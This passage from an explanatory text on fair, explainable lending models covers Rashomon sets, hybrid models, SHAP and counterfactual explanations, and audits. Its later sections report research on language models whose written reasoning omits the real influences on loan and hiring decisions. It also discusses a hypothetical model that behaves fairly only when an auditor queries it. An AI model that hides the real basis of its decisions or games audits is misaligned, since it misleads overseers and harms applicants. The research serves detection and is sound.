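where $h^*$ is the most accurate model of that type and $\alpha$ is the largest size allowed. The gap is the selection rate of one group minus that of the other. Solving for the largest gap as well gives the full range. The researchers tried this on points scores and on decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees. Within 1% of the best training accuracy, they found models that clearly favoured a protected group and others that clearly harmed it. Strict limits on size narrowed the range and sometimes hurt particular subgroups more than others, which supports part of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's concern.

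One of their points scores predicts credit card default for anyone with more than ten points. It gives five points for each of two late payments, two points for each of several other things, and two points for being a woman. The penalty for women is visible without a statistical test. A man with only those two late payments has ten points and is not predicted to default, while a woman with the same record has twelve and is.

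A lender that looks only at accuracy could end up with any model in the set. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, found that a model drawn at random from the set is much less fair than the fairest one. They considered every possible pattern of yes-or-no decisions, including some that no learning algorithm would produce, so their result probably overstates how much fairness a lender could gain. They recommend setting $\epsilon$ as high as the business can accept, because the number of models in the set grows quickly as $\epsilon$ increases. In large datasets, the average model in the set is less accurate than the best by nearly the full $\epsilon$, so the lender should expect to lose about that much accuracy.

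Dai and colleagues also cite work showing that finding the fairest model is computationally hard in general, and that a model may be less fair on new data than it was during the search. For short decision trees, the lender can avoid part of the problem by listing every near-best tree with the method in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022). For rule sets, *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) concludes that a representative sample may be enough to find a rule set that is both accurate and fair.

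If a lender refuses an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved, the lender also needs a reason for its choice of model. Choosing the model with the smallest gap between groups is easier to justify than choosing the first one the software produced.

### Readable decisions for some people

A hybrid model uses readable rules for some cases and sends the rest to a black box. One example for the COMPAS data has three rules. Two predict that people aged 30 or over will not reoffend, one if they have no prior crimes and the other if they have one to three. The third predicts that people aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes will reoffend. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, handles everyone else, including everyone under 24.

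Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, measured how often the readable rules cover people in different groups. If the lender's rules covered 450 of the 600 people in group A and 140 of the 400 in group B, coverage would be 75% and 35%, a gap of 40 percentage points. They tested four methods of building hybrid models, using COMPAS and two US census datasets, and compared coverage by age, gender and race. With each method, they trained 10,010 models on resampled data and kept those whose accuracy was close to the best.

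In some cases the coverage gap was close to 100 percentage points, so one group nearly always got readable decisions and another almost never did. Gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people. With one of the methods on COMPAS, the rules generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of other groups. Individual treatment was often arbitrary too, because in that middle range of coverage, equally accurate hybrids often differed in whether they sent a given person's case to the rules or to the black box.

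The researchers then changed two of the methods to reject any rule list with a coverage gap above 5 points in the training data. This sharply reduced the gaps on new data and had little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. It also often made the predictions more equal. For example, the researchers tightened one method's limit on the gender gap in coverage from 25 points to 5 for COMPAS models that used rules for at least three quarters of defendants. The gap in the share of actual reoffenders flagged fell from about 25 points to 18, and the gap in the share of all defendants flagged fell from about 22 to 16. Limiting the coverage gap did not make individual treatment less arbitrary.

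Equal coverage is a limited goal. A group could have high coverage because one blunt rule refuses most of its members, and Jabbar Zare and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand decisions about them better when the rules cover their cases. Still, a lender that advertises a hybrid as "80% explainable" should say which applicants the rules cover.

### A procedure for choosing

Rudin's advice is a good starting point for a lender, because readable models usually do well on the kind of data lenders have. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result is a reason not to accept the first short model that predicts well.

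1. Before seeing any results, write down the fairness measure, the largest acceptable gap, the maximum length of the model and the number of extra mistakes it will accept. Otherwise it can set the limits to suit a favourite model.
2. Train the best complex model it can, as a benchmark. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, and this comparison would supply the figures.
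3. Search the readable models for the smallest gap within the accepted number of mistakes.
4. Test the best candidates on borrowers whose records played no part in the search, again using many splits.
5. If no readable model passes, look for reliable people in B whom the model lumps together with worse risks, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof does. Then add a feature that distinguishes them, such as seasonal work. Unlike the rule in their proof, this doesn't require the model to use group membership.
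6. If that fails too, consider a hybrid with a limit on the coverage gap, or a black box. Record how many mistakes it avoids and which group benefits.

Suppose the lender wants a gap of at most 5 points in true positive rates and accepts 10 more mistakes per 1,000 loans than the best complex model makes. Its tests give these results:

| Model | Readable? | Mistakes per 1,000 | True positive rate (A, B) | Gap |
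|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best complex model | No | 212 | 75%, 65% | 10 points |
| Hybrid | For 75% of A and 35% of B | 214 | 75%, 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| Most accurate points score | Yes | 220 | 75%, 60% | 15 points |
| Points score with the smallest gap | Yes | 220 | 72.5%, 70% | 2.5 points |

If the lender had tried only the most accurate points score, it would have concluded that readability makes lending less fair. The last score is just as accurate and has a much smaller gap. But compared with the most accurate points score, it refuses 9 more good borrowers in A, and in B it approves 12 more good borrowers and 10 more who will default. The 2.5-point gap is also uncertain because there are so few good borrowers from B on file.

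Rudin also suggests a stricter rule for some high-stakes decisions, which would ban a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. Whether 220 mistakes count as equal to 212 depends on the tolerance, so the lender should set it first. Eight fewer mistakes per 1,000 loans is a weak reason to use a model that applicants can't read and that has a wider gap between groups. If the best readable model had made 260 mistakes, the complex model would be easier to defend, but the lender would need a separate method to explain its refusals.

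## Giving reasons to the person affected

A refused applicant will want reasons whichever model the lender chose. With a readable model, the case worker can quote a rule, but someone still has to apply it to the applicant's case and write the letter. With a model made of 500 decision trees, software has to compute the reasons first. The usual tools are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations, which explain different aspects of the refusal.

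### Dividing up the blame

Suppose the lender uses a separate small score for short loans and approves anyone with at least 5 points:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{missed payments} + \text{years at address}$$

Income is in units of €10,000. An applicant earns €30,000, has one missed payment on file and moved to her address a year ago. She scores 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, so the lender refuses her.

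An attribution compares her with a reference point, here the average applicant, who earns €40,000, has 0.5 missed payments, has spent four years at the same address and scores 10.5. Shapley values, which SHAP computes with the formula given earlier, divide the 6.5-point difference between the two scores among the three features. The score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, so each feature changes it by the same amount regardless of the order in which the lender learns them.

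| Feature | Average applicant | This applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €40,000 | €30,000 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | 1 | −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5 |
| Years at address | 4 | 1 | 1 × (1 − 4) = −3 |

Her short time at the address is the largest reason, but that ranking depends on whom she is compared with. Someone with the same income and missed payment who had lived at their address for two years would have narrowly passed. Compared with that person, her time at the address accounts for the whole shortfall of 1 point. A letter that gives a "main reason" should therefore say whom the lender compared her with.

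The numbers also depend on how the software fills in features it hasn't been given. The table uses the common "interventional" version of SHAP, which draws the missing values from all applicants. Another version draws them from applicants who resemble her in the features already given. If people with one year at their address earn €35,000 on average, then with this version, giving the software only her time at the address lowers the expected score by 4 points instead of 3, because it also suggests a lower income.

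Attributions are harder to interpret when a model does more than add up a separate contribution from each feature. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that a feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature in an additive model, but can depend on all the features in other models. In one of their examples, a model of heart disease, the attributions for age rose with age among similar patients, yet raising one patient's age while keeping everything else fixed lowered the predicted risk. The attributions for other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, which someone looking only at the attributions for age would miss.

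### Years at address and recent migration

Her short time at the address may reflect recent migration, in which case the score could be using a proxy for ethnic origin. (The section on choosing data covered how to measure proxies.) Her attributions can't show whether it is. Suppose group A has 600 people and group B has 400. If both groups average four years at their addresses, the overall average is four years. It is also four years if A averages five years and B two and a half. She gets the same −3 and the same letter in both cases, but in the second case the feature lowers group B's average score by 2.5 points relative to group A's.

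Even that gap wouldn't prove the rule unfair. The lender would also have to show how well years at an address predict repayment in each group, and whether another feature would predict it well enough with a smaller gap. All of this requires figures for whole groups, which only the lender has.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish justifying the use of a model, which concerns everyone it might judge, from contesting one past decision and from recourse, which aims at a better decision in future. Developers and decision makers have to show that the model is reliable, because ordinary applicants can't be expected to audit it. On this view, the lender should publish its group figures without waiting for an applicant to realize she needs them.

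### Finding the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation starts from her shortfall of 1 point. An extra €5,000 of income would add the missing point, and so would one more year at the address. With a larger model, software has to search for such changes. Popoola and Sheppard give the standard formulation, which comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

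The applicant's real features are $x$, the altered ones are $x'$, $f$ is the scoring function and $y'$ is the score she needs. The first term penalises missing that score, the second penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

To add up changes in euros and years, the distance $d$ has to put them on one scale. It can divide each change by how much the feature typically varies. If incomes vary by €20,000 and time at an address by three years, €5,000 counts as 0.25 and one year as 0.33, so the software recommends a higher income. If incomes vary by only €10,000, €5,000 counts as 0.5, and the software recommends waiting a year. Neither scale reflects which change is easier for her.

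The result also depends on $\lambda$. With the first scale and $\lambda = 1$, the formula is smallest at a raise of €4,375, which brings her score to 4.875. If she followed this advice, she would be refused again. With $\lambda = 100$, the suggested raise is €4,994, which is still slightly too small. The software should round the figure up and check that an applicant with the suggested changes would pass.

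Later methods fix some of these weaknesses. Popoola and Sheppard list DiCE, which produces several different counterfactuals, and FACE, which looks for changes that people could plausibly make. DiCE might give this applicant both options, so she could choose.

Counterfactuals are practical because they can be produced without examining the model's internals and most people find them easy to follow. Huang and Grote cite psychological research suggesting that children learn to reason about how the past could have gone differently between the ages of five and twelve. Understanding attributions requires more statistical knowledge.

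### Advice that stops working

Suppose the applicant finds a job in another town that pays €5,000 more. She moves, and her years at the address go back to zero. Her new score is 7 − 3 + 0 = 4, and the lender refuses her again. The advice was correct only if nothing else changed. Causal recourse methods are meant to account for such effects, but they need a reliable model of how one feature affects another.

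With a more complicated model, an applicant who makes the suggested change may still be rejected. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with savings of $4,000 who learns that she needs $14,000 to be approved. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that more than $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. With a random forest, both assumptions can be false, and she couldn't tell this from an ordinary counterfactual.

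Their remedy is an explanation card, which adds the limits of the advice to the advice itself. Formally, a counterfactual $x_C$ is stable if there are lower and upper limits $l$ and $u$ such that

$$f(x) \ge t \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } l < x < u,$$

where $x_C$ lies between the limits and $t$ is the score needed. They prove that a counterfactual with no such region around it, and none around the applicant's current position either, provides no reliable information about how the model behaves. The region can still be uselessly small, so the card has to give its size.

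The advice on one card, built from a decision tree trained on German credit data, is that the applicant should open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice still holds if she saves more, provided she doesn't open a checking account, but a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the result. The checking account condition is odd, and a lender that had to print it might reconsider the model.

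### Evidence that a decision was wrong

So far the applicant has accepted the refusal as correct and tried to earn an approval. She may instead think the refusal was a mistake. Suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. Her true score is 6 − 0 + 1 = 7, above the 5 she needs. But software that looks for changes she can make would skip the missed payment, because she can't undo it. It would recommend a raise or a year's wait, and she might never learn that the missed payment was on her file. Huang and Grote find counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors like this.

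Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove a more general limit. Suppose a complex model refuses a loan applicant at €30,000 but would approve her at €30,010. If a €10 difference can't justify different decisions, one of them must be wrong, but it may be the approval. She has shown only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case, as nearly every model does. The paper has a similar result for LIME, a method that fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs near one applicant. If LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would raise her chances, the model probably makes a mistake near her case, but her own refusal may still be right.

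They argue that, by its own standards, a lender should reverse a decision when the applicant has better evidence. The clearest case is a wrong entry whose correction changes the outcome. The applicant could also supply relevant facts the model didn't include, such as a record of repaying loans abroad. Such a record would be especially useful to a recent migrant whose short time at her address counts against her.

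Another form of evidence comes from the Rashomon set, the many models that predict about equally well. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, varying only arbitrary choices such as random seeds, and 65 refuse her while 35 approve her. If she deserves approval on the available features, 65 of the models are wrong about her. If she doesn't, 35 are. So whichever answer is right, a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 35% chance of being wrong:

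$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min\{P(\text{approve}), P(\text{refuse})\}$$

A lender could reasonably send such cases to a human reviewer. It should be careful not to treat agreement among models as proof that a refusal is fair, because 100 models that all refuse her may have been trained on the same unfair records. The bound also assumes that her features are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

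Both groups of researchers want applicants to be able to test their own what-ifs. Huang and Grote suggest a limited number of tries. The applicant could enter zero missed payments, see her score rise to 7, and know that the disputed entry decided her case. She has to know about the entry first, so the lender should show her the data it used. Showing the data is probably the cheapest change in this section, and it would correct the clearest mistakes.

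### Hollow explanations

SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) argues that European firms may be able to meet their legal duty to explain by giving reasons that are almost useless to the recipient. It describes a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, which found that most academic work meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so. It also draws on a legal argument from Poland.

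In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) calls technical explanations of credit scores a "regulatory fiction". Developers designed these explanation methods to find faults in their own models. Górski cites studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of SHAP or LIME, two such methods. Average weights can also mislead, because a model might give income half the weight overall even though credit history decided a particular case.

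Górski wants firms to give a justification instead. A judge justifies a ruling by setting out the facts, the applicable rules and an argument connecting them, and isn't expected to describe which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just report that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

This is good advice about form, but it carries a risk. Górski accepts that the way people reach a decision and the way they defend it often differ. The unfaithful letter described earlier, which blamed debts instead of a postcode, could look like a fine justification if the lender argued it well. The argument therefore has to start from the model's real reasons. (The next section covers how to test them.)

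A better explanation method isn't enough to give people reasons they can use. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by how well their properties match the AI Act's requirements, but leaves out how firms present the results to people because that varies between sectors and organisations. A lender could pick the highest-ranked method and still send applicants a letter they can't use.

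Poor reasons can do harm if they persuade people to give up challenging a decision. The ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports that explaining how the AI works made people trust court rulings more and reduced their intention to appeal unfavourable ones. That is a good result when the ruling is right. But a drop in appeals doesn't prove that a lender's explanation letters have improved, because applicants may have been discouraged rather than satisfied.

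### When one group gets worse explanations

Explanations can also be less accurate for one group than for another. Suppose an explanation method uses a simple copy of the 500 trees, and the copy matches their decisions for 95% of people in group A and 80% in group B. Then 80 of the 400 people in B would receive reasons for a decision the lender didn't make, even though the overall figure, 89%, sounds tolerable. Limited data on the smaller group, discussed earlier, is one cause of such gaps.

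The recommended changes can also be harder for one group to make. Take two applicants who are both 1 point short. One earns €40,000, has missed two payments and has lived at their current address for two years. The other earns €20,000, has missed one payment and has lived at their current address for three years. The lender tells both that earning €5,000 more would be enough, but that's a 12.5% raise for the first and a 25% raise for the second. A lender that compares the changes only in euros would report no gap.

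An explanation may also be harder for some people to use. If it advises applicants to stay at the same address for another year, a homeowner can easily do so, but a tenant whose lease ends in March may be unable to. A letter in official German is also less helpful to a recent immigrant.

Popoola and Sheppard's survey proposes a single definition of explanation fairness to cover these problems. Let $E$ be the explanation, $X_{\text{rel}}$ the features that are relevant to the task, and $G$ the group. Explanations are fair if, for every $x$,

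$$P(E \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, G = A) = P(E \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, G = B).$$

Among people with the same relevant features, the mix of explanations should be the same in both groups. The relevant features exclude the protected attribute and its proxies.

The result depends on whether the lender treats years at address as a relevant feature or excludes it as a proxy. If it's relevant, the small score passes automatically, because any two people with the same three features get the same attributions. If it's a proxy, the definition compares people with the same income and missed payments. Suppose those in A have lived at their addresses for five years on average and those in B for two and a half. Their attributions for that feature average +1 and −1.5, so the score fails. The lender therefore has to decide whether years at address is a legitimate reason before it can apply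 the definition, just as it had to decide who counts as similar under individual fairness.

The survey adds more specific requirements, including equal average costs of recourse and an equal ability to understand, contest and act on explanations. It identifies no existing measure of that ability. The lender could at least give the same letter to readers from each group and ask what they would do next.

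Researchers began with the easier quantities. The survey credits Ustun, Gupta and their colleagues with measuring unequal recourse costs in 2019, and Zhao and colleagues with comparing the quality of explanations between groups in 2023. In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) measured whether explanations are equally stable for two groups. They computed SHAP and LIME attributions for a person and averaged the two. Then they altered the person's features slightly, by adding noise or blanking some out, and recorded the total change in the attributions, $\Delta$. The stability score is $1/(1+\Delta)$, so 1 means the attributions didn't change. The reported gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

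They compared four ways of training a model. Their own method, FEU, searches for a balance between accuracy, equal selection rates and equally stable explanations. Adversarial learning trains a model against a second one that is trained to predict people's groups. The reductions method builds a fairness constraint into training, and reweighing was described earlier. The table shows how the methods performed on German credit records and students' mathematics results.

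| Method | Credit: selection rate gap | Credit: stability gap | Students: selection rate gap | Students: stability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEU | 12 points | 0.01 | 16 points | 0.004 |
| Adversarial learning | 14 points | 0.05 | 3 points | 0.07 |
| Reductions | 15 points | 0.03 | 4 points | 0.003 |
| Reweighing | 24 points | 0.01 | 4 points | 0.002 |

On the student data, adversarial learning gave the most equal selection rates and the least equal explanations. A stability gap of 0.07 could mean that small changes to the inputs shift the attributions by a total of 1 in one group and 0.75 in the other. On the credit data, reweighing had the widest gap in selection rates but tied for the smallest gap in stability. So a lender can't infer one kind of equality from the other. Reweighing did well on both on the student data, which suggests the two don't have to conflict.

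The differences between methods are less certain than they look in the table. Popoola and Sheppard used only 100 samples for the explanations, so a gap of 0.01 could easily be noise. Adversarial learning used a neural network, while reductions and reweighing used logistic regression, so the type of model may explain part of the difference. The scores also measure stability, not accuracy. Software that gave income the same weight in every explanation would score a perfect 1 in both groups, even if the explanations were wrong.

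### A model refusal letter

For the applicant with 4 points, a letter could read:

> We have decided not to offer you a loan because you need 5 points on our computer score, which estimates how likely people are to repay, and you have 4. Your income of €30,000 a year gives you 6 points, a missed payment dated 3 May takes away 3, and one year at your address gives you 1. If any of these facts is wrong, you can tell us. Without the missed payment, you would have 7 points and we would approve the loan. Compared with our average applicant, your short time at your address lowered your score by 3 points, your income by 2 and the missed payment by 1.5. You would have 5 points with an income of €35,000, or with two years at your address, if the other facts stayed the same. If you move, your years at your address start again from zero, and another missed payment would take away 3 points. We will use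 this score until 31 December next year, after which the rules may change. We count years at an address because people who had moved recently repaid less often in our records. We know this may be unfair to people who are new to the country, and we publish our approval rates for different groups, with and without this question, on our website. If you have repaid loans in another country, we will consider any records you send us. You can ask for a person to review this decision, and she can change it. You can tell her anything you think we have missed, and you can try different figures in our online calculator before you call.

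The sentence about people who are new to the country will worry the lender's lawyers as much as the public statement on fairness did. If the lender can't defend the question about addresses in a letter, it should look for a better question. The promise to keep the score until a fixed date could also be a problem, because the lender may want to update the model sooner. It could instead honour the old threshold for anyone who followed its advice.

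Before sending letters like this, the lender can go through a checklist. The first two items draw on European guidelines that Górski recommends.

1. The letter names the kinds of data used and explains why each is relevant.
2. It explains how the lender built the score and what part the score played in the decision.
3. It shows the applicant's own entries, including those she can't change.
4. It says whom the lender compared her with when ranking the reasons.
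5. It offers more than one route to approval where there is one, and someone has run each route through the model to confirm that it works.
6. It says what would cancel the advice and how long the advice will last.
7. It tells her how to correct an entry, add evidence and reach a person who can reverse the decision.
8. A person has already looked at the case if many equally good models would have approved her.
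9. It says where to find results for whole groups.
10. The lender has compared the accuracy of its explanations and the cost of its advice across groups, and readers from each group could say what the letter allows them to do.

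## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The letter about the short-loan score is easy to check because anyone can redo the sum. If 500 decision trees or a language model made the decision, a letter could be just as clear and still give the wrong reason. The lender would have to test the model itself to find out, because comparing the letter with the applicant's file wouldn't reveal the error.

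### Why a plausible reason may be wrong

Feature attributions can spread the effect of one cause across several features. Suppose an applicant's postcode, branch and years at her address each lower her score by 4 points, mainly because people with similar details tend to belong to group B, and her debts lower it by 6. A letter that gives only the largest factor will list her debts, even though the three features associated with group B lower her score by 12 points in total. Popoola and Sheppard warn that attributing a decision to proxies in this way can obscure where discrimination comes from. Someone can also make an after-the-fact explanation look fair when the model is not.

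Language models that write out their reasoning can omit what influenced their answers. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model follows the hint and whether its reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a 2026 paper, cites a finding that models trained to reason step by step acknowledge relying on such hints less than 20% of the time.

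*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well, as with a long calculation. But a model can accept or refuse a loan application without writing anything, and it can usually give respectable reasons for either answer.

Some tests remove or alter the model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four: asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, rewording it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite the mistake or the filler, the model probably didn't need the text. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deletes one sentence at a time. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18%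 of sentences were necessary, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics problems. Deletion may make the reasoning look less important than it is, because a sentence can matter even when another one repeats it. None of these tests can identify an influence that the model never wrote down.

### What explanations cannot certify

Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. Part of their argument is that each person in the data belongs to only one group, so the data doesn't show how the model would have treated her as a member of the other.

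Suppose that at one branch everyone in group A lives in the five postcodes and nobody in group B does. One model takes off 10 points for living elsewhere, and another takes off 10 points for belonging to B. Both give every customer of that branch the same score, so no explanation computed from those scores can tell the models apart, however many customers there are. This part of the argument is sound, but the lender can still tell them apart by making up an application from someone in B who lives in the five postcodes and running it through both models.

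Their formal proof is meant to rule out certification even with made-up applications. It assumes a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on real applicants. Passing the audit would prove nothing about such a model, but the proof's conclusion depends largely on this assumption. The assumption is much harder to satisfy if the auditor submits ordinary applications, unannounced, through the same channel as customers.

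The proof also fits badly with the survey's definition of explanation fairness, which covers only the explanations. Under that definition, two models with identical explanations are equally fair even if their decisions differ. The proof makes sense only if "unfair" refers to how the model treats people. On that reading, fair-looking explanations are never enough to show that a model is fair, but an auditor can still identify an unfair model by testing its decisions. Popoola and Sheppard are more optimistic about models that are readable by design, because nobody has to infer their decision rules from outside.

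### Changing one detail at a time

A paired-input test changes one attribute, holds everything else fixed and counts how many decisions change. Suppose a lender tests a language model that reads loan applications as free text. The lender makes two versions of each of 2,500 applications, one with a name common in group A and one with a name common in group B. In 60 pairs the model approves only the A version, and in 30 it approves only the B version. In the other 2,410 pairs, both versions get the same decision.

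The A versions receive 30 more approvals in 2,500, an effect of 1.2 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. It ignores the pairs that didn't flip, because they favour neither name. If the name made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ flips one way and $c$ the other, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-30)^2}{60+30} = 10.$$

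Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.2% of the time. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference between $b$ and $c$ before squaring, which makes the test slightly stricter and gives 9.3 here.

A lender that tests many attributes needs a stricter threshold, because some will look significant by chance. With 50 attributes, a common correction divides the usual 5% limit by 50. The statistic then has to reach 10.8, and this result falls just short.

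The net effect of 1.2 points also doesn't measure how many applicants the name affects. If 60 decisions had flipped each way, the net effect would be zero, even though 120 applicants would have received a different decision under another name. Some flips are random, because language models often answer the same question differently. The lender can estimate how many by submitting each application twice without changing it.

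For a model that takes a table of features, the lender can change the postcode instead of the name. If the model has no column for group membership, changing the group will never flip a decision, but this doesn't show the model is fair.

The test can also start from the stated reason. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors identified as decisive in a model's reasoning and checking whether its decision changes too. Suppose 100 of the lender's letters cite debts as the main reason. The lender lowers the debts in those applications to an average level and reruns the model. If the scores barely move in 30 cases, those 30 letters are wrong. The lender should compare scores rather than just decisions where it can, because lower debts might raise an applicant's score from 30 to 45 without changing the decision.

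### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) combined paired inputs with a check of the models' written reasoning. The method did not require anyone to choose in advance which attributes to test. The seven models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). They judged 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

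1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might sway a decision.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor. A further check removes factors whose versions differ in other ways too.
3. The tested model decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. The system drops any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped. Repeating a detail from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.
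5. McNemar's test, corrected for the number of factors, decides which of the remaining effects are real.

The table shows the effects that passed. Each range gives the difference in approval rates between the two versions.

| Task | Gender | Race, ethnicity or religion | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Five models favoured women, by 2.8 to 5.1 points | Five favoured Black candidates, by 2.7 to 5.1 points | One favoured Spanish speakers, by 4.0 points |
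| Loans | Five favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points | Two favoured minorities, by 2.0 to 6.0 points | Three favoured good English, and two of these also a formal tone, by 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Admissions | Three favoured women, by 2.6 to 6.0 points | Four favoured minorities, by 2.6 to 5.8 points | None |

In one loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 points more often when they belonged to a minority religion, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. Ethnicity had a larger effect, 6.0 points, but the model cited it in only 1.7% of flipped cases. In one of these ethnicity cases, the model refused a janitor described as Caucasian because his stated income of $156,564 looked too high for the job and might be fraudulent. When the application described the same janitor as African American, the model approved him and described the same income as strong.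 Either reason would look sensible in a decision letter, so the problem is visible only when the two decisions are compared.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions that an attribute causes, whether or not it is unfair. A preference for well-written applications is therefore a bias, though some lenders might defend it. The same factor can go unstated in one task and be cited in another. In a follow-up hiring test, good English raised a model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of its responses.

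Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning often included guesses about applicants' ethnic origin, sometimes with a note that it was irrelevant. These guesses count as mentions toward the 30% threshold, so the system could clear a model whose decisions depend on ethnicity even when its reasoning calls ethnicity irrelevant. Grok's short list of hidden influences is therefore weak evidence that it treats people more equally. Training in step-by-step reasoning didn't lead models to mention more of the candidate factors. QwQ-32B mentioned almost the same share as a comparable model without that training.

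The automatically written versions sometimes differ in more than one respect. In the published example for tone, the formal applicant wants a holiday so that his family can recharge, while the casual one wants to relax and have a great time. The model may have reacted to the mention of family rather than the tone. Still, the method worked well when the researchers planted preferences. It found 34 of the 40 that they had told a model to hide, and correctly set aside all 40 that they had told it to state.

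### Different reasons for the same finances

A model can also give different reasons when its decision stays the same. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 8,373 American mortgage applications that real lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. The researchers made a second version of each application that kept the applicant's own finances but replaced the neighbourhood's figures with those of a mostly White one in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. They tested four small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-Open-Finance-8B.

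Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. Mistral-7B's decisions hardly changed, but when it denied both versions, it usually gave more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood one. The difference in the number of reasons was significant in 12 of 15 combinations of state and ethnic group.

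An audit that only counted flipped decisions would have passed Mistral-7B almost everywhere, even though the model gave some applicants longer lists of problems to fix depending on where they wanted to live. The differences are modest, at least for Llama-3.1-8B, where the widest gap was 2.46 reasons versus 2.27. The test was also somewhat artificial, because the prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which a cautious lender would leave out.

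### Why hiring studies disagree

In the mortgage study, models mostly disadvantaged minority neighbourhoods, while Arcuschin and colleagues found hidden preferences for minorities. Hiring studies also disagree about which groups models favour. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models favoured Black and female candidates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that the favoured group depended on the model. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found higher salary estimates for men.

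| Study | Models | What differed between versions | Whom the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and 27B, Mistral Small 24B | Names, or colleges | Black and female candidates, by up to 12 points |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo and 13 later models from eight companies | Names | GPT-3.5-turbo: White and male names, by about 2 points. Later models: Black and female names, or nobody |
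| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral | Names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words | Men, with salary estimates 1% to 2.8% higher |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | Japanese names | Women, though not clearly for Llama |
| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 8B, Phi 3 Mini, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Stated sex or race, and the job advertisement | Men and White candidates under some wordings |

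The age of the model explains some of this. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. No later model significantly favoured White names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers trying to make models behave well first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality, but their case for a change over time rests on one model from 2023.

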